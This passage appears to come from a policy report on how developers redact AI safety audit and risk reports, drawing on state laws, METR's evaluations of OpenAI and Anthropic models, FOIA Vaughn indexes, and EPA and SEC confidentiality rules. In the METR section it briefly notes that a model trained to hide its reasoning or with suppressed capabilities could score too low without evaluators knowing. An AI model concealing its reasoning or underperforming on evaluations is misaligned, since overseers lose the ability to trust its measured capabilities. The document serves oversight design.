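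The following year's auditor checks compliance with the same section, including its redaction rules, and can read the unredacted version of the previous report. The developer must keep that version for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. An auditor in 2029 could therefore find that the developer had cut too much from the 2028 report, although the developer would also redact the report containing that finding. The Act also protects employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, but its definition of those employees does not mention outside auditors.

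| | California, SB 53 | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the redaction rules cover | Framework and model reports | Safety and security protocol | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and annual audit report |
| Must the developer describe each redaction? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
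| Officials' right to a fuller copy | None | On request, with only the cuts federal law requires | None | Access to the audit report on request, but with redactions |
| How long the developer keeps the original | 5 years | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for the audit report, while a model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

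### Control by contract

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, contracts will matter more than statutes, because most of the evaluations that outsiders now publish rest on private agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. The assessor keeps the right to use its work for research and academic publication, provided that it submits the text for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The excerpts count the assessor's own work product as confidential, in particular anything it discovers by using a model that OpenAI has not yet released. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular evaluator's contract may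 differ.

OpenAI lists METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 among the reports published after such a review. METR tested the model before release and sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August. Sato listed cuts from the final report, including the detail and exact wording of an "assurance checklist".

Of the material removed, the checklist matters most to METR's argument. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes it as a set of answers from OpenAI that made METR more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. If a developer had trained a model to hide its reasoning, or knew of a technique that made it far more capable, the scores could be too low and the evaluator might never find out from tests alone. METR's conclusion therefore depends on the answers, and readers of the GPT-5 report have to accept METR's judgment that removing the details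 did not affect that conclusion.

In its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table summarizing OpenAI's assurances. These included statements that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR believed the summary was accurate but had not independently verified the statements. One entry records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Those assumptions supported METR's estimate that models over the next six months would fail at least half of tasks that take a human expert more than 20 hours. METR had guessed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in internal use 60 days before release, and the confidential information later let it judge this with more confidence. The public can see the guess and the final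 estimate but not the confidential information.

OpenAI had much more formal power over what METR published than it used. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving METR's conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But it also acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR repeated this warning nearly word for word in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the basic arrangement had lasted at least seven months.

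OpenAI describes its review more broadly than METR does, saying in its post that the review covers both confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can help readers, since a developer may catch a real mistake in an evaluator's account of its systems. But inaccuracy is also the natural objection for a developer to raise against an unwelcome finding, and when the developer can also refuse approval, the evaluator may find it easier to soften a sentence than to defend it.

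METR defends the arrangement as reasonable, arguing that developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that an experimental evaluation can develop faster without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Sato similarly said of GPT-5 that such a review was reasonable for a public output that METR did not intend as formal oversight. However, a developer gains more control over what is published as it gives more access. METR could freely publish whatever depended only on information that had since become public. It needed OpenAI's permission for the parts that depended on raw reasoning, models without safeguards and answers to confidential questions, all of which make an evaluation more informative.

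METR's assurance also covers only published reports. If a developer refused to approve a report altogether, readers might never learn that it existed, so a long run of published reports with no complaints would look much the same whether refusals were rare or common. METR helps by stating at the top of its posts who had the power to stop publication. OpenAI's later pilot with Apollo Research goes further by protecting unfavourable conclusions, and Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who comment on redactions. A contract could also let the evaluator announce that the developer had refused to approve a report, without revealing its contents, so that readers would know a report was missing even if the refusal stood.

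## Redaction criteria, visible marking and itemised logs

If a developer publishes its redaction criteria before it writes a report, readers can compare each cut with them. For example, if the criteria allow cuts only for trade secrets and security details, readers can see that a black box labelled "reputation" breaks the rules. An auditor or employee who objects to a cut can also cite the criteria. Without them, the developer can decide to cut an embarrassing sentence and then look for a reason.

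Readers can check redactions against the criteria only if the criteria rule out some redactions, each cut is visible, and each cut comes with a reason specific enough to compare with the criteria.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's criteria are in section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions and gives four reasons for making them:

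- legal compliance, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties
- intellectual property, including technical details of models and training methods, trade secrets and "other confidential business information"
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

Readers of the invented filter finding could use this list to sort the missing passages. The name of the leaky feature falls under public safety, and the number of customers falls under intellectual property. A test result that only makes the developer look bad fits none of the four categories, although a company could plausibly call an unpublished failure rate confidential business information.

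Anthropic also writes that its reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" these four. A redaction for a fifth reason would be consistent with the policy, so the list shows readers which reasons Anthropic considers ordinary, but they cannot use it to prove a violation. The open wording has a legitimate purpose, since nobody can foresee every kind of sensitive fact. Anthropic could keep that flexibility and still give readers a complete list at any given time by promising to publish each new reason before relying on it.

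Anthropic makes a firmer commitment on marking, promising to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report. The promise was new in version 3.4, although Anthropic notes that its previous risk report already met the standard. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the duty more loosely, as disclosing "at a high level, when we make redactions". A single sentence at the front of a report might satisfy that description, but it would not satisfy section 3.5. Anthropic commits to less on reasons. It only aims to give a brief justification for redactions and warns that many justifications will be very high-level. The marking promise does not cover Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it also publishes in redacted form.

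A redaction mark can give readers very little information. One item in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can see that the appendix exists and that it comes between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Its title is hidden, and readers can't work out its length because the next appendix starts on the same page of the public version.

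Anthropic used a more informative kind of mark in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The contents list refers to a "Model 2", apparently a stand-in name for an unreleased model. A consistent stand-in lets readers follow one model through a long argument without learning what it is, as "feature A" did in the filter finding. Anthropic also visibly cut an incident from the report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed that incident among three things that would settle the questions the article raised.

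### Narrow lists and open ones

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. The company can still redact what they publish, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the permitted redactions as limited, covering areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These grounds are much narrower than those in section 3.5, although "such as" leaves this list open too. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

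Anthropic redacted far more in a separate project that had begun earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

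That reason could fall under either of two headings in section 3.5. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

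The safety half of this argument is reasonable, since a reader who fears rapid AI progress should not want to spread the means of achieving it. But it has no obvious limit, because almost any valuable training secret would help a rival go faster. A developer could therefore present nearly all its trade secrets as hazards and claim the greater deference that readers give to public safety. Readers also cannot tell how much rivals already know. If Anthropic had labelled each redaction "commercial", "safety" or both, readers could at least have seen how many were made for commercial reasons alone.

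Published terms for other companies are no stricter. For the Frontier Risk Report, all four companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR acknowledged setting a relatively high bar for pushing back. OpenAI's review of evaluators' drafts also covers factual accuracy, which isn't a reason for secrecy.

The evaluator METR (2026) has its own criteria, which sort information into six confidentiality levels, from public to a level that only the researchers directly involved may see. At the most restricted end, METR staff use codenames and limit who knows which developer they are working with. These levels govern access to information inside METR and don't specify what METR would agree to cut from a report.

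METR has marked redactions more specifically since the Frontier Risk Report. Its November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is close to a redaction log, but it covers only the cuts METR judged important. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used in-line descriptions. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

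### The Vaughn index

American courts have required itemised accounts of withheld text for more than fifty years. Under the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies must release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. In the early 1970s, a law professor named Robert Vaughn asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, claiming several exemptions, and a trial judge accepted its defence, a sworn statement that described the documents only in general terms.

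In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the lower court's decision. The court reasoned that Vaughn had to argue against exemptions for documents he had never read, while the agency knew what they contained and had an incentive to claim too much. A trial judge could read the hundreds of pages alone, but would have no opponent to point out weak claims, and an appeals court would have to repeat the work. The court therefore required the agency to justify its refusal in detail, separate the exempt parts of each document from the rest, and provide an index matching each withheld part to its justification, now known as a Vaughn index.

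In *Founding Church of Scientology v. Bell* (1979), the same court required agencies to put the index in one document, describe each withheld record or deletion, and state which exemption they claim for each and why it applies. An adequate entry might read: "Memorandum of 4 March from the regional director to the chief of personnel, two pages; paragraph 3 withheld; names an employee who complained of harassment; personal privacy." This entry doesn't identify the employee, but it tells the requester enough to argue that the agency should remove only the name and release the rest of the paragraph. Since 2016, Congress has also required agencies to show that they reasonably foresee harm from release, unless another law forbids disclosure.

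An agency can explain each record or deletion separately in an itemised index, or define a class of records and give one explanation for all of them in a categorical index. The Supreme Court accepted categorical reasoning in *NLRB v. Robbins Tire* (1978), a dispute over witness statements that a labour agency had collected for a pending case. The Court reasoned that releasing such statements before the hearing would generally interfere with enforcement, so the agency did not have to prove harm for each statement.

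A categorical index works when disclosing any record in the category could cause harm. Test questions about growing a pathogen would make a good category for an AI audit, since any one of them could help an attacker. "Training information" would be too broad, because it could include both a harmless remark about scheduling and a figure the auditor's conclusion depends on. This kind of index takes less work than an itemised log and reveals less, but readers cannot use it to spot a record that does not belong.

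### Refusing to say whether a record exists

Sometimes even a log entry would reveal the secret. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to report on the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, an answer now called a Glomar response. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court allowed for that kind of answer but required the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why it could not say more.

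A Glomar response works only if an agency routinely gives it even when it has no records. If the agency refused to answer only when it had records, every refusal would reveal that they existed. The response also fails once the secret is public. In 2013, the same court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because officials' public statements had made it implausible that the agency had none.

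An AI developer might want to neither confirm nor deny that a report withholds information about a classified government test or an unannounced model. Anthropic's promise to disclose the existence of each redaction rules this out, whereas the state laws require a description only as far as secrecy permits. An auditor that had to protect such facts could print the same sentence in every report, for example that it neither confirms nor denies taking part in classified testing. Readers would then know which subject the auditor does not discuss, but not whether a particular report withheld anything about it.

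### A log for an AI audit report

A redaction log for an audit report can borrow most of its columns from the Vaughn index: location, length, type of content, ground for withholding, and expected harm. Three more columns are useful. The first records who decided to redact, since this may be the developer or the auditor, whereas under the Freedom of Information Act the agency makes the first decision to withhold. The second states whether the redacted passage supports a conclusion, since readers of an audit report want to know whether its argument holds up, while a requester may want records for any reason. The third gives a date for reviewing the decision.

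Here are three entries for the filter finding, in which 12 of 400 attempts succeeded, all through file upload. The sentence numbers refer to the full version.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Sentences 3 and 5 | Sentence 5 | Sentence 5 |
| Length | Under 5 words, in two places | One number | 5 to 15 words |
| Type of content | Name of a product feature | Number of customers | How often staff check for misuse |
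| Ground | Public safety: unfixed security flaw | Confidential business information | Public safety: security procedure |
| Harm expected from release | An attacker would know which feature avoids the filter and could try to steal an account that has it | Competitors would learn how many customers have the feature | An intruder using a customer's account would know how soon staff would look |
| Who decided | Developer proposed, auditor agreed | Developer proposed, auditor agreed to a range | Developer, over the auditor's objection |
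| Supports a conclusion? | No; the label "feature A" is enough to follow the argument | Yes; "fewer than 50" replaces the number | Yes; nothing replaces it |
| Review date | When the auditor confirms the fix, or 1 June 2027 if earlier | 1 December 2027 | Same as R1 |

With the entry numbers in the text, the middle of the public finding would read:

> All 12 used [R1: feature A], which the filter does not scan, and every attempt through that feature succeeded. The developer had not closed this gap when our testing ended. It offers [R1: feature A] only to [R2: fewer than 50] vetted business customers, [R3].

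A reader can now ignore R1, since knowing the feature's name would not change the argument. They lose almost nothing from R2. R3 is the one to pursue, because the favourable conclusion relies partly on a check that the developer won't describe, and the auditor thought readers should see it. The reader might ask whether the developer would at least confirm that its staff review the accounts every week. If the three redactions had been unexplained black boxes, the reader would not have known which one to ask about.

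The rule that governs the report must also allow the reason given for a redaction. The reason given for R2 would satisfy Anthropic's policy, but in Illinois the developer would have to show that the number of customers was a trade secret.

The auditor should fill in the log's column on whether each redacted passage supports a conclusion, because the auditor wrote the argument and the developer has an interest in answering "no". For a developer's own risk report, an outside reviewer could do this. Totals at the end of the log, such as the number of entries and how many support a conclusion, would let readers compare one year's report with the next. A report of more than a hundred pages, like Anthropic's in February 2026, might need many entries, so the auditor could group routine material by category as long as every passage that supports a conclusion has its own entry.

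### Boilerplate, leaks and missing drafts

A developer could complete every column of the log without explaining why the text was redacted. The entry for R3 might read, "operational information; confidential; release could harm the developer's interests; supports a conclusion in part". Agencies have often filled in Vaughn indexes like this. In *King v. Department of Justice* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an FBI index that relied on codes and stock descriptions to justify withholding national security material. In a 2021 case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the same court rejected some of the FBI's claims of foreseeable harm because its explanations were too generic.

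A judge can order an agency to write a better index, but a voluntary audit has no judge, so the auditor would have to refuse to sign until the entries were specific. An explanation is boilerplate if it would still be true of a different entry. "An intruder would know how soon staff would look", for example, makes sense only for R3. Anthropic's explanation in November, that the information could accelerate other developers, covered most of METR's best evidence. Readers can learn something about the motive for the cuts from it, but they can't use it to distinguish one cut from another.

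Reasons that are too specific can reveal the redacted text. If the harm listed for R1 were that an attacker could hide a request in a document, most readers would guess file upload. The length of a redaction can also give a word away when there are only a few candidates, so the log above uses ranges. The column on conclusions is risky too. If an auditor concludes that research has become twice as fast and logs a redacted figure as the main support, a competitor can estimate the figure. In November, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

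Whoever writes the log has to balance these two faults, and readers of a vague entry can't tell whether the writer was being cautious or evasive. METR's remark helps a little, because METR had seen the evidence and had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the difficulty. In a court case, an agency can also give the judge a fuller explanation in private.

A more serious limit is that a log records only the differences between two texts, so it omits any changes made before the first was written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, so a log would have been empty. But the reviewers had made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback. They told readers about these changes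 and said they judged that none affected their conclusions. A less candid evaluator might not have disclosed this.

Evidence can also stay outside the report. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, it saw the five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A log of cuts from that section would have listed the five passages but not the other material. A log also cannot list what the auditor never saw. NDTV reported that the METR staff inside Anthropic still cannot access customer data, privileged information or model architecture. Findings that depended on these would never reach a draft. METR says it will describe such limits in its reports.

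An auditor could narrow the gap by dating and saving the complete draft before the developer reads it, then logging every later change, including corrections and softened wording. It could also list the evidence it requested but did not receive. Neither step would help if there were no report. Any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers could have learned of a withdrawal only if METR had published the list of participants at the start.

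## Overclaimed confidentiality and the duty to substantiate it

A redaction log records the reason for each cut, but that reason may be weak, so someone has to ask the developer for proof. Substantiation is the evidence and reasoning that a company must supply to support a claim of confidentiality. Two American regulators with long experience of such claims have taken opposite approaches. Since 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to demand substantiation from chemical companies and rule on many of their claims. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, began letting those companies redact contracts without asking first.

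### Why companies claim too much

Claiming confidentiality takes a company little effort. It can't undo the disclosure of a secret formula to a competitor, but it can always publish information later if it has withheld too much. Officials rarely check these claims, so a company seldom faces consequences for an unnecessary one.

Suppose a company would lose $1 million if a rival used a passage, and marking it confidential costs $50 in lawyer's time. Marking it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival would otherwise use it is above 1 in 20,000, so the company will mark almost everything. Now suppose the company must also write a $5,000 justification, and officials check a quarter of all claims. Each weak claim they check fails and costs the company another $20,000 in legal fees. A weak claim now costs about $10,000 on average and protects the passage three times in four, so it is worthwhile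 only if the chance is above about 1 in 75.

These costs mostly deter careless claims. If publishing an embarrassing passage would cost the company $500,000 in lost business, a confidentiality claim that succeeds three times in four is worth $375,000 on average, and the company will readily spend $10,000 on it. To deter that company, officials would have to check most claims and refuse the bad ones.

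Officials have their own reasons to be lenient with confidentiality claims. Under U.S. chemical law, an official who knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information can go to prison for up to a year, but the section that sets this penalty has none for approving a claim that should have failed.

### Chemical companies and the EPA

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company must notify EPA before it starts making a new chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that about 95 per cent of these notices contained information claimed as confidential. That figure alone isn't proof that companies overclaimed, because it includes notices with only one claim, and a company with a new chemical often has a secret to protect.

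The report also cites a 1992 EPA study that found extensive problems with inappropriate confidentiality claims. EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. EPA chose claims that looked both unjustified and important, mainly those over health and safety studies, so the withdrawals don't show how many of the other claims were unjustified, and EPA lacked the staff to find out.

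The confidentiality claims also hampered other officials, because EPA generally could not share the material with them. When Illinois regulators used TSCA data in a study that chemical companies and EPA supported, they found toxicity information that belonged in emergency plans. They also identified companies that had apparently reported information to EPA but not to the state, although Illinois law required them to tell the state.

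Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in 2016. A company must now state that

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- no other federal law requires disclosure
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position
- it has a reasonable basis to believe that others could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering

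A company official must certify the statement, and EPA warns that a knowing and wilful misrepresentation is a crime. The company must also substantiate most claims by answering questions in writing. For example, EPA asks whether the information appears in trade publications, whether an agency or court has already ruled on it, and exactly how disclosure would lead to the harm.

EPA then has 90 days to decide. It must review every claim that the identity of a chemical already on the market is confidential, and a representative sample of at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. If it refuses a claim, it must give reasons and wait 30 days before publishing the information, so that the company can ask a court to block publication. If EPA misses its deadline, the claim stands.

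Congress also limited what companies can claim as confidential. EPA may release health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, except for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. But Congress excused companies from substantiating claims for several kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, customers' names and specific production volumes.

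EPA's first rule under the new law left out one of the four grounds, reverse engineering. The agency keeps a public inventory of about 86,000 chemicals and lists roughly 18,000 of them under generic names to protect their identities. In 2017 it asked companies that wanted to keep a name secret to justify the secrecy. It had proposed more than twenty questions, including whether the chemical leaves the factory in products, waste water or emissions, and whether a competitor could identify it by analysing the product, but the final rule had only seven.

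The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued, and EPA replied that the group could only speculate that any particular question would change a decision. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019) because the agency relies on the questions to gather the information it uses to make decisions. The court also rejected EPA's explanation that it had only made the list more succinct, writing that "succinctness means no unnecessary words; it does not mean no words at all". The 2017 rule still required a company to assert that rivals could not reverse-engineer its chemical, but never required it to support the assertion.

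The court rejected the group's other four challenges and left the rule in force while EPA fixed the gap. In February 2020 EPA added questions on reverse engineering, according to InsideEPA's *Lawyer Offers Steps To Shield CBI From Reverse Engineering Under CDR* (2020). ("CBI" in these titles stands for confidential business information.)

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received between June 2016 and 1 April 2025. EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 of them. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61 per cent), denied every one in 3,042 (28 per cent), and split its decision in 1,168 (11 per cent). Companies lost at least part of their claim in nearly four cases out of ten, even though they knew they would have to give reasons.

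Some of these companies may have had a real secret and explained it badly, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure dishonesty. It also excludes the claims that Congress exempted from substantiation, which may be worse because nobody tests them. Still, the contrast with 14 challenges a year suggests that the old system let through many claims that would have failed a review.

The reviews are also slow. EPA lists 17,364 cases as under review, which cannot be right, because its other figures allow for only 7,520. The October 2024 edition gave 7,121, which is much more plausible. Either way, thousands of claims were awaiting a decision, and claims stay protected while they wait.

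### Listed companies and the SEC

Listed companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, where investors can read them. Before 2019, a company that wanted to black out some terms first had to send the SEC a confidential treatment request, arguing that the terms were not material to investors and that disclosure would cause competitive harm. Since 2019, under rules that followed a 2015 statute called the FAST Act, companies have been able to redact terms without prior approval. They must still believe that the terms are sensitive and immaterial, and SEC staff can ask to see the full contract afterwards.

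This history is useful because researchers can measure how investors react to what they read. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) studied contracts that companies had redacted with the SEC's permission. Dealers sell a share for more than they pay for it, and they widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. When companies redacted information, the part of the gap that reflects this fear grew. Investors also traded the shares less and found it harder to trade in quantity without moving the price.

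If the redacted terms had really been immaterial, dealers probably would not have cared. But the result doesn't prove that redaction caused the change, because companies were more likely to redact if they were losing money or faced strong competition, and either could make dealers nervous anyway. Similarly, Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016) found that among companies selling shares to the public for the first time, those that redacted sold their shares at a larger discount.

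*Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) uses short interest to look for redactions that hide bad news. Short interest is the amount of a company's stock that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that its price will fall. According to Bao, Kim and Su's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that requested confidential treatment when short interest was unusually high later had worse profits and share prices, and a greater risk of a crash in the following year. Companies that requested it when short interest was low later did better, as one would expect if they were protecting something valuable.

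These companies had to justify their redactions to the SEC, but that requirement did not prevent requests that appear to have hidden bad news. An official who reads a contract can judge whether its price terms would interest a competitor, but will find it harder to tell whether the company would have requested secrecy if the terms had been good.

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more after the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance. Insider trading also became more pronounced, although share prices reflected news no more slowly. They concluded that at least some of the redacted information is material to investors and that reducing the SEC's oversight may not serve investors' interests.

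More redaction does not by itself show more abuse, because some companies with real secrets may previously have decided that requesting redaction was not worth the trouble. The insider trading is stronger evidence of abuse, because executives can profit from knowing a redacted term only if it matters to the share price, and such a term should not have qualified for redaction.

Redactions can also distort what researchers know about a whole industry. *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023) found that a widely used loan database rarely includes fees that borrowers had redacted, so studies that use it to measure the cost of debt may be biased. Comparisons of AI developers based on their public reports could be biased in the same way if several developers withhold the same number.

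California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it in New York and Illinois resemble the SEC's system after 2019 more than EPA's, because developers redact without prior approval. Evidence from securities filings suggests that developers would redact less if they needed prior approval, but that some self-serving redactions would still get through.

### Argus Leader and the meaning of "confidential"

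A claimant's burden also depends on what it has to prove, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court lightened that burden for companies that give information to the federal government. The case began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The Freedom of Information Act exempts commercial or financial information given to the government if it is "privileged or confidential". The Act does not define "confidential", and since 1974 most federal courts had asked whether release would probably cause substantial competitive harm to decide what qualified.

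In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court dropped that test. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Three of the nine justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

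The change makes confidentiality claims easier to substantiate because a company controls whether it keeps information private. Under the old test, it had to explain how a rival would use the information. Now it mainly has to show that it kept the information to itself, which it can do as easily for an embarrassing test result as for a valuable formula. A separate requirement to foresee harm from release limits this effect, but that requirement applies to the agency, not the company.

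The harm test still applies in chemical law after the ruling. Under TSCA, a company has to meet both the general exemption and the Act's own conditions, which include substantial competitive harm. EU law also includes serious harm in its three-part test for confidential information. A legislature that wants AI developers to show harm could therefore write the requirement into the statute. If the statute required only that information be "confidential", a federal agency holding an AI audit report would probably have to accept a developer's routine secrecy as most of the proof of confidentiality.

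### Questions with bite for AI reports

"Would disclosure harm your business?" is a poor question because every claimant will answer yes. EPA abandoned a better one, which was whether a chemical leaves the factory in a product. A chemist could check the answer, and a truthful answer might defeat the claim. The table lists some equivalent questions for AI audit reports.

| Withheld material | Question for the developer | Answer that would defeat or weaken the claim |
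|---|---|---|
| Training method | Have you or your staff described it in a paper, patent, talk or job advertisement? | Yes, in about the same detail |
| Training method | What could a rival do after reading this passage that it cannot do now? | Nothing specific |
| Training method | Could a rival work it out by using the released model? | Yes, with ordinary access |
| Compute | How close have outsiders' published estimates come? | About as close as the withheld figure |
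| Compute | Why would a range not be enough? | The developer gives no reason |
| Safeguard | Have you fixed the flaw, and who confirmed it? | Yes, and the auditor tested the fix |
| Safeguard | How did the testers find it? | By trying an obvious feature as ordinary users |

The chemical model needs the most change in how it treats training methods. EPA's *What to Include in CBI Substantiations* lists manufacturing processes first among the information that needs no substantiation. Training methods are the closest thing AI developers have to manufacturing processes, and they were among the things Anthropic redacted from its 2025 risk report. A law that copied TSCA's exemptions would excuse developers from justifying some of the most important redactions. A better rule might exempt routine details but require substantiation whenever the redacted passage supports one of the report's conclusions.

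The question about reverse engineering would matter more for some developers than others. Anyone can inspect the architecture of a model with publicly released weights, so a claim that the architecture is secret would fail. A developer that sells access only through its own servers could make a stronger claim, but should still have to explain what users can infer from the model's answers.

When a developer withholds a compute figure, it is usually most useful to ask whether it could publish a less exact one. The EPA can release aggregate production volumes, in ranges if necessary, even when each company's own figure is confidential. A US federal regulation on import duty disputes goes further, requiring a company that withholds information to publish a summary detailed enough for readers to understand its substance. Numbers generally meet this standard if the company gives them as indices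 or within 10 per cent of the true figure. If the company believes that no summary is possible, it must fully explain why.

Suppose a developer had told METR that effective compute grew fourfold between two models. Under that rule, the published range might be "between 3.6 and 4.4 times". If the developer argued that this range would reveal too much to a rival, it could propose "between 2 and 8 times", from which a safety researcher could still see that effective compute had not grown a hundredfold. The developer would have to justify the width of the range instead of withholding the number.

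Safeguard details need more caution, because a public answer can expose a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. In the invented filter report, any of the 30 vetted customers might discover the file-upload flaw by accident, so secrecy protects little against them, though it protects more against an outsider who would first have to steal an account. It therefore helps to ask who would learn something new from the detail and what they could do with it. If a flaw is easy to find, that is also a reason to press the developer to fix it quickly.

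Questions about earlier disclosure should also cover disclosures by other companies. According to *TSCA CBI Substantiation Guidance* (2020), from the chemical industry association SOCMA, EPA treats a confidentiality claim as belonging to the chemical rather than the company, so if one company fails to keep the chemical's identity confidential, every company's claim to it fails. This is harsh on a company that guarded the secret well, but redacting something a competitor has already published achieves little.

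The three US state laws on frontier AI require a developer to describe its redactions, but not to supply evidence, answer set questions or have an executive certify that its reasons for them are true. No agency publishes how many redactions it has accepted or refused.

An auditor could put much of this in its contract. The contract could list the questions before the work begins and require that a passage stay in the public version unless the developer answers them within, say, 14 days. Congress used a similar default in 2016, when it told EPA to move an active chemical to the public part of the inventory if no company asked to keep its identity secret. A developer with a real secret loses nothing under such a default if it is willing to explain the secret.

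### What it costs to answer

Chemical companies complain that substantiating their confidentiality claims is a heavy burden. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports worries about how EPA will notify companies, how they can track old claims, and what happens when the employees who made those claims have left. Companies have asked EPA to group claims by chemical instead of handling each submission separately. In 2026 the chemical maker Arkema sued to stop a disclosure.

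The burden on the agency is just as serious. EPA has a backlog and had to extend a deadline for reviewing older chemical identity claims from February 2024 to February 2026. In 2024, because of technical problems, it sent final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals.

AI audits would produce far fewer claims. EPA received about 25,000 cases in just under nine years, or roughly 2,850 a year. If five developers each published four reports a year with 20 redactions in each, officials would have 400 redactions a year to review. The difficulty would be finding reviewers who understand the material. Mistakenly approving a redaction would leave readers uninformed for longer, but mistakenly refusing one could reveal a training method that cost a great deal to develop. That risk is a good reason to let developers appeal before publication, as chemical companies can, but a weaker reason not to ask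 them to justify their redactions at all.

The evidence for a confidentiality claim can also be as sensitive as the secret itself. To prove that a rival could not infer a training method from a model's answers, a developer might have to describe the experiments that came closest to revealing it. To show that a safeguard flaw is dangerous, the developer would have to explain how an attacker would use the flaw. Chemical companies may therefore mark parts of their substantiation as confidential, according to the eCFR. The public may then see neither the secret nor the full case for keeping it.

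This limits who benefits directly, because the answers can persuade only a regulator or auditor who is allowed to read them. Everyone else has to judge by the outcome. EPA helps by publishing a spreadsheet of its final decisions with a summary of the reasons for each. An AI auditor could do something similar at the end of a report by stating, for example, that the developer asked to remove 20 passages and that the auditor agreed to remove 13, replaced four with ranges and refused three requests. Readers who cannot see the answers would at least learn that someone had tested them and found some inadequate.

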